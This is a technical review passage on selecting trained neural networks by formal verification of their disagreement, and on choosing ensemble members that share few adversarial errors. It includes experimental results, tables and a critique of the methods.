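5. Recalculate the scores among the remaining networks and remove more, until the scores are nearly equal or a set number of rounds has passed.

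A pool of 16 networks has 120 pairs. The PDTs don't change when networks leave the pool, so the verifier is needed only in step 2. The scores do change, since a network with one extreme output raises the score of every other network. Removing it makes the differences among the rest easier to see.

Amir and colleagues tried two other removal rules. One sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between neighbouring scores, and removes every network above the gap. The other applies either this gap rule or the original rule, whichever removes more networks in that round.

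Nearly equal scores can still be high. When only two networks remain, each one's score is the PDT between them, so the scores are equal even if the networks' outputs can differ by 1,000. The final scores therefore need to be checked for size as well as similarity. In some runs, Amir and colleagues also stopped once no score was above 2.

### An example with three networks

Suppose that training examples cover only inputs between 0 and 1, and that three trained networks compute these functions:

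- N₁(x) = ReLU(x)
- N₂(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)
- N₃(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1)

N₁ and N₃ are the functions used earlier to show that two networks can agree on every test, and N₂ also returns x on the training range. Over the region from −2 to 2, N₁ and N₂ differ only below zero, and their largest difference is 1, at x = −2. N₁ and N₃ differ only above 1, and their largest difference is 2, at x = 2. N₂ and N₃ differ both below zero and above 1, and their largest difference is also 2.

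| Network | PDT with N₁ | PDT with N₂ | PDT with N₃ | Disagreement score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N₁ | – | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| N₂ | 1 | – | 2 | 1.5 |
| N₃ | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |

Because 25% of three networks rounds up to one, the procedure removes N₃. The two remaining networks both score 1, so it stops.

If the true function is N₁, this result is reasonable, although the procedure also keeps N₂, which has errors of up to 1. If the true function is N₃, the procedure has discarded the only correct network and kept two that are wrong for every input above 1. The PDTs are the same in both cases, and the verifier computes them correctly. The Karenina hypothesis fails in the second case because N₁ and N₂ are wrong in the same way.

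The verifier's counterexamples could still help someone choose which inputs to label. For example, at x = 2, N₁ and N₂ both give 2 while N₃ gives 0.

### Bounding the difference directly

Verifying a joined network can be inefficient, because a general-purpose verifier bounds the two halves separately and may not account for their shared input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The first ranges from −2.1 to 2.1 and the second from −2 to 2. Subtracting one range from the other gives −4.1 to 4.1, but the true difference is 0.1x, which stays between −0.1 and 0.1.

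Keeping formulas in x instead of ranges solves the problem until the formulas pass through a ReLU that could be on or off. The older verifiers that Paulsen and colleagues examined then had to go back to ranges. When the team joined a network to an exact copy of itself, ReluVal still had not proved the outputs equal after several hours, and DeepPoly could not prove this no matter how long it ran.

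Differential verification bounds the difference between the networks instead. It matches each neuron in one network with the neuron in the same position in the other, and calculates limits on their difference layer by layer. Let n and n′ be the outputs of two matched neurons, and w and w′ the weights on their connections to the next layer. Then

w′n′ − wn = w′(n′ − n) + (w′ − w)n

The term w′(n′ − n) passes on the existing difference, and (w′ − w)n adds the effect of the change in weight. For two identical networks, both terms are zero in every layer, and ReluDiff proves the networks equal in less than a second. ReluDiff also tightens its limits by using the fact that a ReLU can shrink the difference between two values but never enlarge it. If the limits are still too loose, it splits the region along the input that seems to affect the difference most and repeats the calculation on each part.

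Paulsen and colleagues compared three methods on a network with four hidden neurons and a copy with its weights rounded to whole numbers. Bounding the two networks separately gave a range of −25.76 to 22.93 for the difference, and bounding them as one joined network gave −21.36 to 19.13. One pass of ReluDiff gave a much tighter range, −0.53 to 6.81. In their larger experiments, ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties, while no other tool proved more than 413, and ReluDiff was often 10 to 100 times faster.

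The same researchers then developed NeuroDiff, which uses finer approximations. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) introduced VeryDiff in *Revisiting Differential Verification*. It represents each neuron's value, and each difference, as a weighted sum of shared unknowns that each lie between −1 and 1. This preserves more information about how the two networks' values are related than separate ranges would. The table compares VeryDiff with other tools on ACAS Xu networks and on networks that read handwritten digits (MNIST). In each pair, one network is a pruned version of the other, with some connections removed.

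| Networks | Other tool | Pairs of results proved close: VeryDiff | The same: other tool | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 150 | 121 | 15 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 150 | 110 | 141 |
| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 352 | 175 | 517 |
| MNIST | Marabou | 352 | 10 | 184 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuroDiff | 169 | 121 | 43 |
| MNIST | NeuroDiff | 457 | 410 | 4.5 |

The speed-ups cover only queries both tools settled, and the comparison with NeuroDiff used a slightly different property. Teuber and colleagues warn that the figure of 517 may be exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN spent most of its time on one preparatory step. α,β-CROWN also found more counterexamples on MNIST, 110 against 62.

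Amir and colleagues used the verifier Marabou for their PDTs, but a saving of this size probably would not carry over to that work. ReluDiff assumes two closely related networks, and Teuber and colleagues expect smaller speed-ups when the weights differ more. Networks trained from different random seeds may have no useful match between neurons. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, but a comparison by position would then match the wrong neurons. Differential verification is better suited to a later step, such as checking that a pruned copy of the selected network still behaves like the original.

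### Why full equivalence is often too strict

For classifiers, the natural requirement is that both networks choose the same class for every input in the region, which Teuber and colleagues call Top-1 equivalence. Close scores don't guarantee this. If one network gives two classes scores of 1.00 and 0.99, and the other gives them 0.99 and 1.00, each score differs by only 0.01 but the networks choose different classes.

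Pruning almost always moves the boundaries between classes slightly, and any input between the old boundary and the new one gets a different class. A large region will nearly always contain such an input, so the verifier returns SAT even if the networks are practically interchangeable. Teuber and colleagues consider Top-1 equivalence over large regions typically impossible to prove for pruned networks. Earlier work on equivalence mostly covered small parts of the input space, such as the area around particular images.

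The PDT would have the same problem if the distance were 0 when two networks choose the same class and 1 when they choose different ones. Nearly every pair of image classifiers would then have a PDT of 1 over a large region, so the scores could not rank them. The networks in all of Amir and colleagues' benchmarks have a single numerical output, so the PDT can distinguish small disagreements from large ones.

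Teuber and colleagues propose a weaker requirement for classifiers. The pruned network must choose the same class as the original wherever the original's confidence is at least δ. Confidence here comes from the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. If class i has confidence of at least δ, its score z must satisfy

zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(δ / (1 − δ)) for every other class j

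For δ = 0.9, the lead is at least 2.2. If a verifier proves that pruning never changes the lead of one class over another by as much as 2.2, the pruned network must choose the same class wherever the original is at least 90% confident. Without a minimum confidence, the lead can be close to zero, and even a small change might reverse it. This is why bounding the difference speeds up the confidence-based check but not the check for Top-1 equivalence.

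VeryDiff proved 77 of these confidence-based properties on networks that classify particle jets for the Large Hadron Collider, while α,β-CROWN proved 18. VeryDiff's median speed-up was about 325 times. The check assumes that the original network's confidence is meaningful, which Teuber and colleagues justify by treating that network as already trusted. A pool of newly trained networks has no trusted original, and any of them could be highly confident and wrong in an unfamiliar region.

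### Stated limitations

Amir and colleagues state that their method can't guarantee that the selected networks are correct or generalise. UNSAT answers prove how close the networks are to each other, but inferring correctness from that closeness depends on the Karenina hypothesis. The researchers also expect computing time to be a bottleneck, because each query is NP-complete, even though the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the pool. The complete verifiers they discuss handle only piecewise linear networks.

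The method also requires someone to know the input region in advance. For Aurora, this took expertise in internet routing, because the designers had to translate levels of congestion into ranges for the network's 30 inputs. For example, they let the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged vary between 0.7 and 8. If the inputs come from another neural network, there may be no obvious ranges to choose.

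Giving each input its own range can also allow combinations of values that never occur together. Aurora's inputs describe ten consecutive time steps, and the region lets each value vary independently. The region may therefore include histories that no real connection would produce, and a PDT could depend on one of them.

Finally, the method assumes that each problem has one correct solution, so it can't recognise good networks that use different strategies. If a self-driving car can safely pass an obstacle on either side, one good controller might steer left and another right, so their PDT would be large. If twelve controllers in a pool steer left and four steer right, the four would probably have the highest scores, and the first round would remove them all.

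## Experiments in selecting networks by their agreement

Whether selection by agreement works depends on how trained networks fail on unfamiliar inputs. Amir and colleagues tested the method on four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), driving a car out of a valley (Mountain Car), controlling internet congestion (Aurora) and adding two numbers.

For each task, they repeatedly removed the networks with the highest disagreement scores, measured over an input region that went far beyond the training conditions. They then ran every network in the original pool, including the removed ones, under the new conditions to judge the result.

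### The control tasks

Cartpole, Mountain Car and Aurora use reinforcement learning, in which a network acts in a simulator and receives rewards that depend on how well its actions work. Training adjusts the network's parameters to increase the total reward. Amir and colleagues called a network good if its average reward under the new conditions reached a threshold for that task.

In Cartpole, an attempt ends when the pole falls, the cart leaves the platform or 500 time steps have passed. The training platform ran from −2.4 to 2.4, and the cart started near its centre. In the new setting, the platform ran either from 2.4 to 10 or from −10 to −2.4. A network that had learned to steer back towards position 0 would now drive the cart off the edge. All 16 networks had earned high rewards in training, but only five met the threshold for a good network in the new setting, an average reward of 250.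 The bad networks usually earned less than 100. The selection procedure left three networks, all of them good.

Mountain Car has only two inputs, the car's position and velocity. In the new setting, the flag that the car has to reach was at 0.9 instead of 0.45, and the car started on the other side of the valley, already moving quickly to the left. Of 16 networks, 12 were good. Amir and colleagues report that five networks remained after selection, all of them good, but these five seem to combine the results of separate runs. Removing 25% of the networks in each round left networks 8, 10 and 15, while the two other removal rules left 2, 4 and 15.

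Aurora adjusts the rate at which it sends data, using three measurements of the internet connection from each of the last ten time steps. It started at 0.3 to 1.5 times the connection's capacity in training, but at 2 to 8 times the capacity in the new setting, where the connection could store few waiting packets and so lost most of the excess. Amir and colleagues trained more than 100 networks and chose 16 with high training rewards, of which 7 were good in the new setting. The procedure left three good networks, including the best of the 16, and the first four it removed were the four worst. Training rewards were a less reliable guide, since the best network in the new setting had a lower training reward than at least one of the others.

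The researchers also tested the Aurora networks with link conditions drawn from two bell-shaped distributions instead of a uniform one. The selection stayed the same, because PDTs depend only on the input region. They write that every removed network also had low rewards under these distributions. Four of the removed networks had been good under the uniform distribution, so the researchers probably meant only the bad ones.

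A second batch of 16 Aurora networks trained on episodes of 400 steps instead of 50. Eleven of the networks were good in the new setting, and the procedure kept three of those 11.

### The adding task

Amir and colleagues trained 50 networks to add the first two of ten numbers between −10 and 10, then measured each network's largest error on 100,000 random inputs with numbers between −1,000 and 1,000. They pooled the five networks with the smallest errors and the five with the largest. The selection procedure kept three networks, all from the better five.

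This test was easier than choosing from an ordinary pool because it left out the 40 networks with intermediate errors. It also used errors in the new range to decide which networks entered the pool, which would be impossible if nobody could measure those errors.

The preprint of the 2024 paper gives the surviving networks as 5, 8 and 10 in one place and as 5, 8 and 9 in another. Its list of random seeds indicates that the first set is right. If the ten seeds are numbered in ascending order, network 9 was the second worst of all 50 networks, while network 8 was the best and networks 5 and 10 ranked fourth and fifth. The procedure had therefore removed the second- and third-best networks.

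The three surviving networks were good only in a relative sense. On 5,000 random inputs from the wider range, where the correct sum can be anything from −2,000 to 2,000, their largest errors were 57, 70 and 85. The largest error of any network was 210. On the training range, the survivors' largest errors were about 0.4, so their largest errors grew by a factor of roughly 125 to 230 when the range of inputs grew by a factor of 100. This is fairly good extrapolation.

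Averaging the outputs of the three remaining networks reduced the largest error to 36. The average error was 5.67, almost the same as the best single network's 5.61.

### Comparison with chance

If a pool contains many good networks, a random selection might also contain only good ones. The last column of the table gives the probability of this for a selection of the same size. Amir and colleagues do not report these probabilities, which come from counting the possible selections. For example, there are 560 ways to choose three of the 16 Cartpole networks, and only 10 of them include only good networks.

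| Networks | Good in the new setting | Left after selection | Probability that a random selection is all good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 5 of 16 | 3 | 1.8% |
| Mountain Car | 12 of 16 | 5 | 18% |
| Aurora, short training | 7 of 16 | 3 | 6.3% |
| Aurora, long training | 11 of 16 | 3 | 29% |
| Adding | 5 of 10 | 3 | 8.3% |

For Mountain Car, the fairer figure is 39%, the probability for a single run that leaves three networks. Only Cartpole's result would be very surprising by chance on its own, but the five results together are much stronger evidence. If the experiments were independent, random selections of three networks would succeed in all five about once in 93,000 attempts. Disagreement scores therefore help to identify networks that fail in these settings.

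The procedure is much less useful for identifying every good network. With the 25% rule, it removed all 34 bad networks across the five pools, but also 25 of the 40 good ones. A developer who needs only one good network may not mind this, but removal is weak evidence that a particular network is bad.

Every run with the 25% rule ended with exactly three networks. The Cartpole run took seven rounds to get from 16 to 3, which fits removing 25% of the networks each round, rounded down to a whole number. At three networks, 25% rounds down to zero, so no more are removed. The earlier worked example with three networks rounded up instead. If the code rounds down, the rule would leave three networks even in a pool with no good ones, so the number left is not evidence of how well they agree.

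### Pools with fewer good networks

Three quarters of the Mountain Car networks were good, so Amir and colleagues repeated the selection on smaller pools. They tried every possible combination of the same four bad networks with some of the 12 good ones. The table shows the probability that a network picked at random is good, first from the whole pool and then from the networks kept by the 25% rule and by the gap rule, which cuts at the largest gap in scores.

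| Good networks in pool | Number of pools | Whole pool | After 25% rule | After gap rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 | 71.4% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 8 | 495 | 66.7% | 95.2% | 99.3% |
| 6 | 924 | 60.0% | 86.3% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 495 | 50.0% | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 66 | 33.3% | 54.0% | 63.0% |

Selection improved the odds in every row, but bad networks often remained once they made up half the pool. With four good and four bad networks, the 25% rule left only good ones in 123 of the 495 pools, and the gap rule did so in 375. With two good networks, a rule that leaves three must leave at least one bad one. (The papers list all 66 of these pools as leaving only good networks under the 25% rule, but this contradicts the 54.0%, so the counts are probably in the wrong columns.)

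This is the most informative of the experiments, because developers usually will not know what share of their networks is good. Its main weakness is that the pools overlap heavily. All 2,046 pools in the table contain the same four bad networks, so the results could be quite different with four other bad networks.

### Agreement among good and bad networks

If the Karenina hypothesis is right, good networks should be closer to one another than bad ones. Amir and colleagues checked this on the networks they had removed, because the procedure had selected the remaining ones for low PDTs, which would have biased the comparison.

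| Networks | Average PDT of good pairs | Average PDT of bad pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 8.44 |
| Mountain Car | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Aurora, short training | 20.67 | 26.22 |
| Aurora, long training | 9.32 | 25.3 |
| Adding | 180 | 299 |

Good pairs were closer in all five cases, by 21% to 63%. But the procedure removed only two good networks in Cartpole and two in the adding task, so the average for good pairs in each of those cases comes from a single pair. The difference was smallest for the first batch of Aurora networks, where the averages cover six good pairs and 36 bad ones.

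Even good pairs can have large PDTs. One pair of adding networks had a PDT of 180, so at least one of the two must err by about 90 somewhere in the region, even though both were among the best three of the 50 that the researchers trained.

### The cost of exact PDTs

The networks in these experiments have about 340 to 1,540 parameters, far fewer than the 13,000 in each ACAS Xu network. Amir and colleagues ran each query on a single processor with at most 2 GB of memory.

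| Networks | Inputs | Neurons in each hidden layer | Queries | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 32, 16 | 48,000 | All within 12 hours |
| Mountain Car | 2 | 64, 16 | 10,080 | All within 1 hour |
| Aurora | 30 | 32, 16 | 24,000 | All but 12 within 12 hours |
| Adding | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 2,295 | Over 96% within 1 hour, longest 13.8 hours |

The 12 remaining Aurora queries timed out. Because queries can take hours on networks this small, the method would probably be difficult to apply to much larger ones without a faster verifier.

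Fewer queries would probably be enough. The adding task used 2,295 queries, or 51 for each of its 45 pairs. There are also 51 thresholds from 0 to 1,000 in steps of 20, the precision used for this task, so the researchers may have tested every threshold in turn. The binary search they describe would need only about six steps per pair.

### Gradient search

Because exact verification is slow, Amir and colleagues also tried faster ways to estimate the PDTs. One was gradient search, which starts from an input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that increases the difference between the two networks' outputs fastest. The search can stop at an input where no small change would increase the difference, even though the networks differ more elsewhere in the region, so it gives a lower bound on the PDT.

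The experiments used three versions. The first takes a single step, and the other two take many. The third also adds a penalty when the outputs have the wrong sign, as the conditional distance for Cartpole and Mountain Car requires. The table shows how often each version matched the verifier's PDT, and which removal rules then left only good networks. "Combined" means whichever of the 25% and gap rules removes more networks in a round.

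| Search | Networks | Pairs matched, of 120 | Rules that left only good networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | Aurora, short training | 70 | 25%, combined |
| Single step | Aurora, long training | 111 | 25%, gap, combined |
| Many steps | Aurora, short training | 104 | 25%, combined |
| Many steps with penalty | Mountain Car | 38 | None |
| Many steps with penalty | Cartpole | 56 | None |

On Mountain Car, the search gave too low a value for 35 pairs. It failed on the other 47 because it could not find outputs of both signs. With the verifier's PDTs, all three rules left only good networks on every task.

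Amir and colleagues conclude that verification is crucial to their method. The Aurora results do not support this very well. With the 25% rule, which they used for their main results, even a single step removed every bad network from both batches. The rule seems to work even when many PDTs are inaccurate, probably because each score averages up to 15 PDTs.

The failures on Cartpole and Mountain Car are clearer, but they may be due to the particular search used. The researchers say a search can start from the middle of the region, and restarting from many random points might have found larger differences. Mountain Car has only two inputs, so an even simpler method would be to test a grid of 1,000 positions and 1,000 velocities. A computer can run those million points through a network of this size very quickly, and the largest difference among them would probably be close to the exact PDT.

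### Random samples and ensemble variance

Another substitute was to run both networks on 1,000 random inputs from the region and take the largest difference. This worked on three of the five sets of networks, whichever removal rule Amir and colleagues used. On Cartpole, the 25% rule left the same three networks as it had with the verifier. On the adding task, the gap rule removed the five bad networks and kept the five good ones, whereas with the verifier's PDTs it had also removed a good one.

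Sampling did worse on the other two sets. For the first batch of Aurora networks, the combined rule left the same two good networks as it had with the verifier, but at least one of the other rules left a bad one. On Mountain Car, the gap rule removed only four networks, at least two of them good, so at least two of the four bad networks remained. Part of the problem was that, for over a third of the Mountain Car pairs, none of the 1,000 inputs produced a negative output, so the researchers had to estimate the conditional distance from positive outputs alone.

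They also tried selecting networks by variance, which measures how widely the outputs of several networks are spread on the same input. They ran all 560 possible groups of three Cartpole networks on 10,000 random inputs and looked for groups with low variance. The group with the lowest variance included a bad network.

They take this failure as further evidence for verification, but the experiment changed several things at once. It used average spread instead of the largest difference, ignored the signs of the outputs, and chose a group directly instead of removing networks in rounds. On the same task, 1,000 random inputs were enough when they kept the original distance and removal rules. The lack of a verifier therefore can't by itself explain the failure.

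### How far the results extend

The experiments give reasonable evidence that disagreement scores can rank small networks on a chosen region. They don't show that the selected networks are correct throughout that region, because Amir and colleagues measured success by sampling. A network with a high average reward over thousands of simulated attempts could still fail from a rare starting position. For the adding task, they could have checked the whole region by verifying the networks directly against the correct sum.

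In all four tasks, the researchers could run the networks under the new conditions, so they could have skipped the PDTs and chosen the network with the best results. The method would be more useful where nobody can simulate the new conditions or label inputs from them, but its success would be hard to measure there. Choosing the region may also require a simulator, since Amir and colleagues took some of the input ranges from simulations of the trained networks.

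All of these results come from one research team. The 2024 paper introduced the adding task and the tests of sampling and variance, but its Cartpole, Mountain Car and Aurora results come from the 2023 paper and are not a second confirmation. Amir and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks, so others could repeat the work. A search by title finds no independent replication or larger test, but it could miss one published under a different name.

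## Choosing ensemble members that do not share errors

Developers use selection by agreement to look for a network that they can use on its own. They can also combine several networks for the same task into an ensemble, which gives one answer, usually by averaging the networks' outputs or taking a majority vote.

This helps only if the members err on different inputs. Suppose three classifiers each err on 6% of inputs and decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same input is

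3 × 0.06² × 0.94 + 0.06³ ≈ 1.04%

If all three members err on the same 6% of inputs, the vote errs on that 6% too. The vote can also do worse than its members. If every error is shared by exactly two members, 9% of inputs cause an error (three times 6%, divided by two), and the vote is wrong on all of them.

Averaging works much the same way, except that one member that scores a wrong class far above the correct one can outweigh two that are right. If the correct class leads by 1 point in two members and trails by 3 in the third, it trails by a third of a point on average.

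Networks with the same design and training data share many errors. In *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection*, Amir, Zelazny and colleagues (2022) averaged the outputs of five classifiers for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each classifier erred on about 3.6% of test images, and the ensemble erred on 2.2%. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote would have erred on about 0.04%. With five classifiers for Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, averaging reduced the error only from about 12.7% to 11.8%. A majority vote with independent errors would have erred on about 1.7%.

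### Why robustness depends on overlap

A perturbed image fools an ensemble only if it misleads enough members at once. An ensemble can therefore be robust even when none of its members is. Suppose three classifiers each misclassify some of the images in a small box around an original image, but no two misclassify the same one. At least two are then right about each image in the box, so the majority vote is right throughout the box, although no classifier is robust there on its own.

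In a simpler case, more than half of the members are robust throughout the box and give the same answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (2026) proves that the majority vote is then robust too. But checking each member separately cannot show whether they fail on the same inputs.

Amir and colleagues check the ensemble's members in pairs because checking the whole ensemble as one large network could involve far more cases. Each network they trained has 30 ReLUs, so in the worst case branch and bound has to consider 2⁶⁰ cases for two networks and 2¹⁵⁰ for five.

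### Agreement points and uniqueness scores

The method uses four definitions:

- An agreement point is an input to which every member gives the same label. The experiments used only points that all the networks labelled correctly.
- Two networks have a mutual error near an agreement point if some input within ε of it makes both of them give a wrong label. The input must be the same for both, but the wrong labels may differ. For example, one perturbed image of a 9 might look like a 2 to one network and a 7 to the other.
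- The mutual error score ME(Nᵢ, Nⱼ) is the share of the agreement points near which the two networks have a mutual error.
- The uniqueness score of a member is one minus its average mutual error score with the other k − 1 members:

US(Nᵢ) = 1 − (1 / (k − 1)) · Σ ME(Nᵢ, Nⱼ), summed over every j other than i

In one ensemble of five networks, with 200 agreement points and ε = 0.02, network 2 had 93 mutual errors with the other four members, out of a possible 4 × 200 = 800. Its uniqueness score was therefore 1 − 93/800, or 88.4%. This was the lowest in the ensemble, although network 2 had the highest ordinary accuracy.

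### The query for a pair

Amir and colleagues search for mutual errors by joining two networks side by side with a shared input, as in the PDT calculation. The precondition restricts every pixel to within ε of its value at the agreement point. The postcondition is that, in each network, some other class scores at least as high as the correct one. If the verifier returns SAT, it also gives an image that fools both networks, while UNSAT proves that no such image exists within the ε bounds.

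With ten classes, each network can output any of nine wrong labels, which gives 81 combinations. To save time, the experiments covered only the class that ranked second on the unperturbed image. An UNSAT answer to this narrower query does not rule out mutual errors involving other classes. The uniqueness scores also count a timeout as no mutual error. Both choices can make the scores too high.

### Replacing the weakest member

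The selection procedure works as follows:

1. Train n networks and find m agreement points that all of them label correctly.
2. Choose any k of the networks as the first ensemble.
3. Compute the uniqueness score of each member and pick one with a low score.
4. Calculate the score that each network outside the ensemble would have in its place.
5. Swap in the best of these if its score is higher than that of the member it replaces.
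6. Repeat from step 3 until no swap helps or the time runs out.

Each swap reduces the total number of mutual errors around the agreement points. Pairs that do not include the old or new member stay the same, so the total falls by

m · (k − 1) · (US of new member − US of old member)

The total is a whole number and cannot go below zero, so the procedure must eventually stop. It may stop before reaching the best ensemble, because it considers only one swap at a time.

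The argument Amir and colleagues give does not establish their claim that this process improves the ensemble's robust accuracy on the fixed points. Suppose three networks vote, and a single image near one agreement point fools all of them, which counts as three mutual errors. We replace the third network with one that is right there but shares an error with the first network near another point. The number of mutual errors falls from three to two, but the vote now fails near two points instead of one.

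The argument also places no limit on mutual errors outside the 200 boxes, so two networks with none inside them could still be wrong together on every other input. Agreement points do not support an estimate for other inputs because they are not a random sample. They have to be easy enough for every network to label correctly. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure guarantees nothing over the whole input domain, and they rely on experiments to show that it helps there.

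### Results on digits and clothing

The experiment used ten networks trained on MNIST and ten trained on Fashion-MNIST, each with about 24,000 parameters. The networks in each set differed only in their random seed and formed two ensembles of five. The 200 agreement points were all images of the digit 0 for MNIST and all coats for Fashion-MNIST. Perturbation sizes ran from 0.01 to 0.06 in steps of 0.01.

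The researchers made some swaps that should help and, as a check, some that should do harm. In the harmful swaps, they replaced a member with a high uniqueness score with a network that had a lower one. They then used the verifier to measure the robust accuracy of the complete ensembles. For MNIST, they checked the regions around 200 random test images, which could show any digit.

| Original ensemble | Swaps | Robust accuracy |
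|---|---|---|
| MNIST, networks 1–5 | 9 for 2 | Rose |
| MNIST, networks 1–5 | 9 for 5 | Rose |
| MNIST, networks 6–10 | 4 for 9 | Fell |
| MNIST, networks 6–10 | 4 for 10 | Fell |
| Fashion-MNIST, networks 16–20 | 15 for 20, then 12 for 16 | Rose, except at ε = 0.04 after the first swap |
| Fashion-MNIST, networks 16–20 | 13 for 18, then 11 for 17 | Fell |

The MNIST ensembles were almost always robust at the smallest perturbation sizes and almost never robust at the largest, so differences between them could only appear at the sizes in between. The two improved versions were also robust on nearly every image where the first ensemble was, so the gains are unlikely to be just noise.

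Ordinary accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original ensembles. (An appendix gives 97.7% to 98.7% for the four new MNIST ensembles, which does not fit, because two of them came from an ensemble with an accuracy of 97.3%.)

The MNIST ensembles also became more robust on digits other than 0. On Fashion-MNIST, however, robustness on coats did not imply robustness on other clothing. Amir and colleagues therefore recommend agreement points whose labels are as varied as those in the training data.

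The results are consistent, but they come from few networks. Every MNIST swap involved network 4 or network 9, so the four swaps are not independent tests. The swaps were also not compared with random ones, which might have worked too. At ε = 0.02, any network from the second MNIST ensemble would have had a higher uniqueness score in network 2's place than network 2 did.

Replacing one network can still leave many avoidable mutual errors. In the published scores for ε = 0.02, networks 1–5 had 198 mutual errors in total, and replacing network 2 with network 9 reduced this to 122. The second ensemble, which the researchers chose arbitrarily, had only 47. Ten networks form just 45 pairs and 252 possible ensembles of five. Once a verifier has checked every pair, a computer can add up the mutual errors for all 252 ensembles and pick the one with the fewest.

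### Timeouts

On MNIST, 35% of the queries about a complete ensemble timed out after 24 hours. Only about 1% of the queries about pairs timed out, even with a two-hour limit, and most took a few seconds. Larger ensembles have more pairs (an ensemble of 20 has 190), but each query still involves only two networks.

The timeouts make the size of the improvements uncertain, because measuring robust accuracy required the larger queries. Amir and colleagues blame timeouts for the one Fashion-MNIST result that got worse.

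### Comparison with gradient attacks

Gradient attacks use gradients to search for an image that fools a network. Amir and colleagues adapted three of them to fool two networks at once. The adapted attacks give less weight to a network once they have fooled it, because an attack on the networks' average output could fool one by a wide margin and leave the other unaffected.

They ran each attack and the verifier on all 45 pairs in each of the two datasets, with 200 agreement points per pair and six perturbation sizes. This gave 108,000 queries per method. The table shows how many mutual errors each method found.

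| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, towards the second-placed class | 1,333 | 17,190 | 18,523 |
| Many steps, towards the second-placed class | 3,886 | 21,245 | 25,131 |
| Many steps, towards any wrong class | 5,574 | 22,129 | 27,703 |
| Verifier | 16,826 | 33,152 | 49,978 |

The best attack missed at least 44% of the mutual errors, and about two thirds of those on MNIST. The verifier is clearly better for measuring how often two networks can err together.

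It is less clear that the verifier leads to better ensembles. These are the uniqueness scores for the first MNIST ensemble at ε = 0.04:

| Network | Verifier | One-step attack | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 95.9% | 77.9% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 92.5% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 39.4% | 94.6% | 79.4% |
| 4 | 43.9% | 96.1% | 83.5% |
| 5 | 39.6% | 94.6% | 79.8% |

All three methods rank network 2 lowest and network 4 highest. The one-step attack ranks network 2 lowest at every size from 0.02 to 0.06, although it found only 8% as many mutual errors on MNIST as the verifier did. In the Fashion-MNIST ensemble that the researchers modified, the best attack gave the two lowest scores to the networks they replaced, 16 and 20. Amir and colleagues argue that attack-based scores are too optimistic and separate good ensembles from bad ones less sharply. This is true, but choosing which member to replace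 requires only a ranking.

### Diversity or individual robustness

A robust network will have few mutual errors with any other network, since two networks cannot both be wrong more often than either one is. A high uniqueness score may therefore mean that a network errs on different inputs from the others, or just that it seldom errs. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* does not separate these explanations. An obvious comparison would be with an ensemble of the five networks that are most robust individually. Selecting them would take 10 queries per point, each about a single network, instead of 45.

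The choice of ensemble members matters because robustness can vary a great deal between training runs, as *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports. For ensembles of four language models, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) finds that the correlation between disagreement and the benefit of voting changes from −0.80 to +0.26 after controlling for the members' accuracy. With the same control, the correlation between shared failures and the benefit of voting stays negative, at −0.38. Counting shared errors is therefore probably a better guide than counting disagreements, but it still requires controlling for accuracy.

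### Training members to err differently

Choosing from a finished pool can help only if the pool contains networks that fail in different ways. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) compared three pools of MNIST classifiers. They estimated how many different perturbations of an image an attacker would need to fool a given share of each pool. In one pool, the networks differed only in their starting weights, like those in the 2022 experiments. This pool was easier to fool with few perturbations than a pool that also mixed network designs and training methods. The mixed pool also had a higher average accuracy (99.2% against 98.0%), so diversity may not be the only reason for the difference.

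They also took 20 classifiers from the mixed pool and trained them further on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher network. The number of perturbations needed to fool 85% of them fell substantially. Each classifier on its own was about as easy to fool as before, so testing the networks individually would have missed the change.

Making each ensemble member more robust can make the members share more errors. In *LOTOS*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2024) limited how quickly each network's output could change with its input. This made individual networks more robust, but an image that fooled one member became more likely to fool the others. A training method designed to counteract this raised the robust accuracy of CIFAR-10 ensembles by 6 percentage points against attackers who could not see inside the networks.

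In *Learning from Peers*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train each member with more emphasis on images where the other members differ most in their confidence in the correct class, since its own vote is most likely to matter there. Their CIFAR-10 ensemble classified 51.75% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, compared with 47.71% for the next best method. It was also more accurate on unperturbed images, at 85.74% compared with 81.21%. Another setting raised accuracy on unperturbed images to 89.14% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.74%. The AutoAttack figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed.

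### Certificates for whole ensembles

Randomised smoothing can certify an ensemble without examining its members' internal calculations. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

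can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal distribution with probability p below it, and the length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. Since p comes from a sample of noisy copies, the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, unlike an UNSAT proof.

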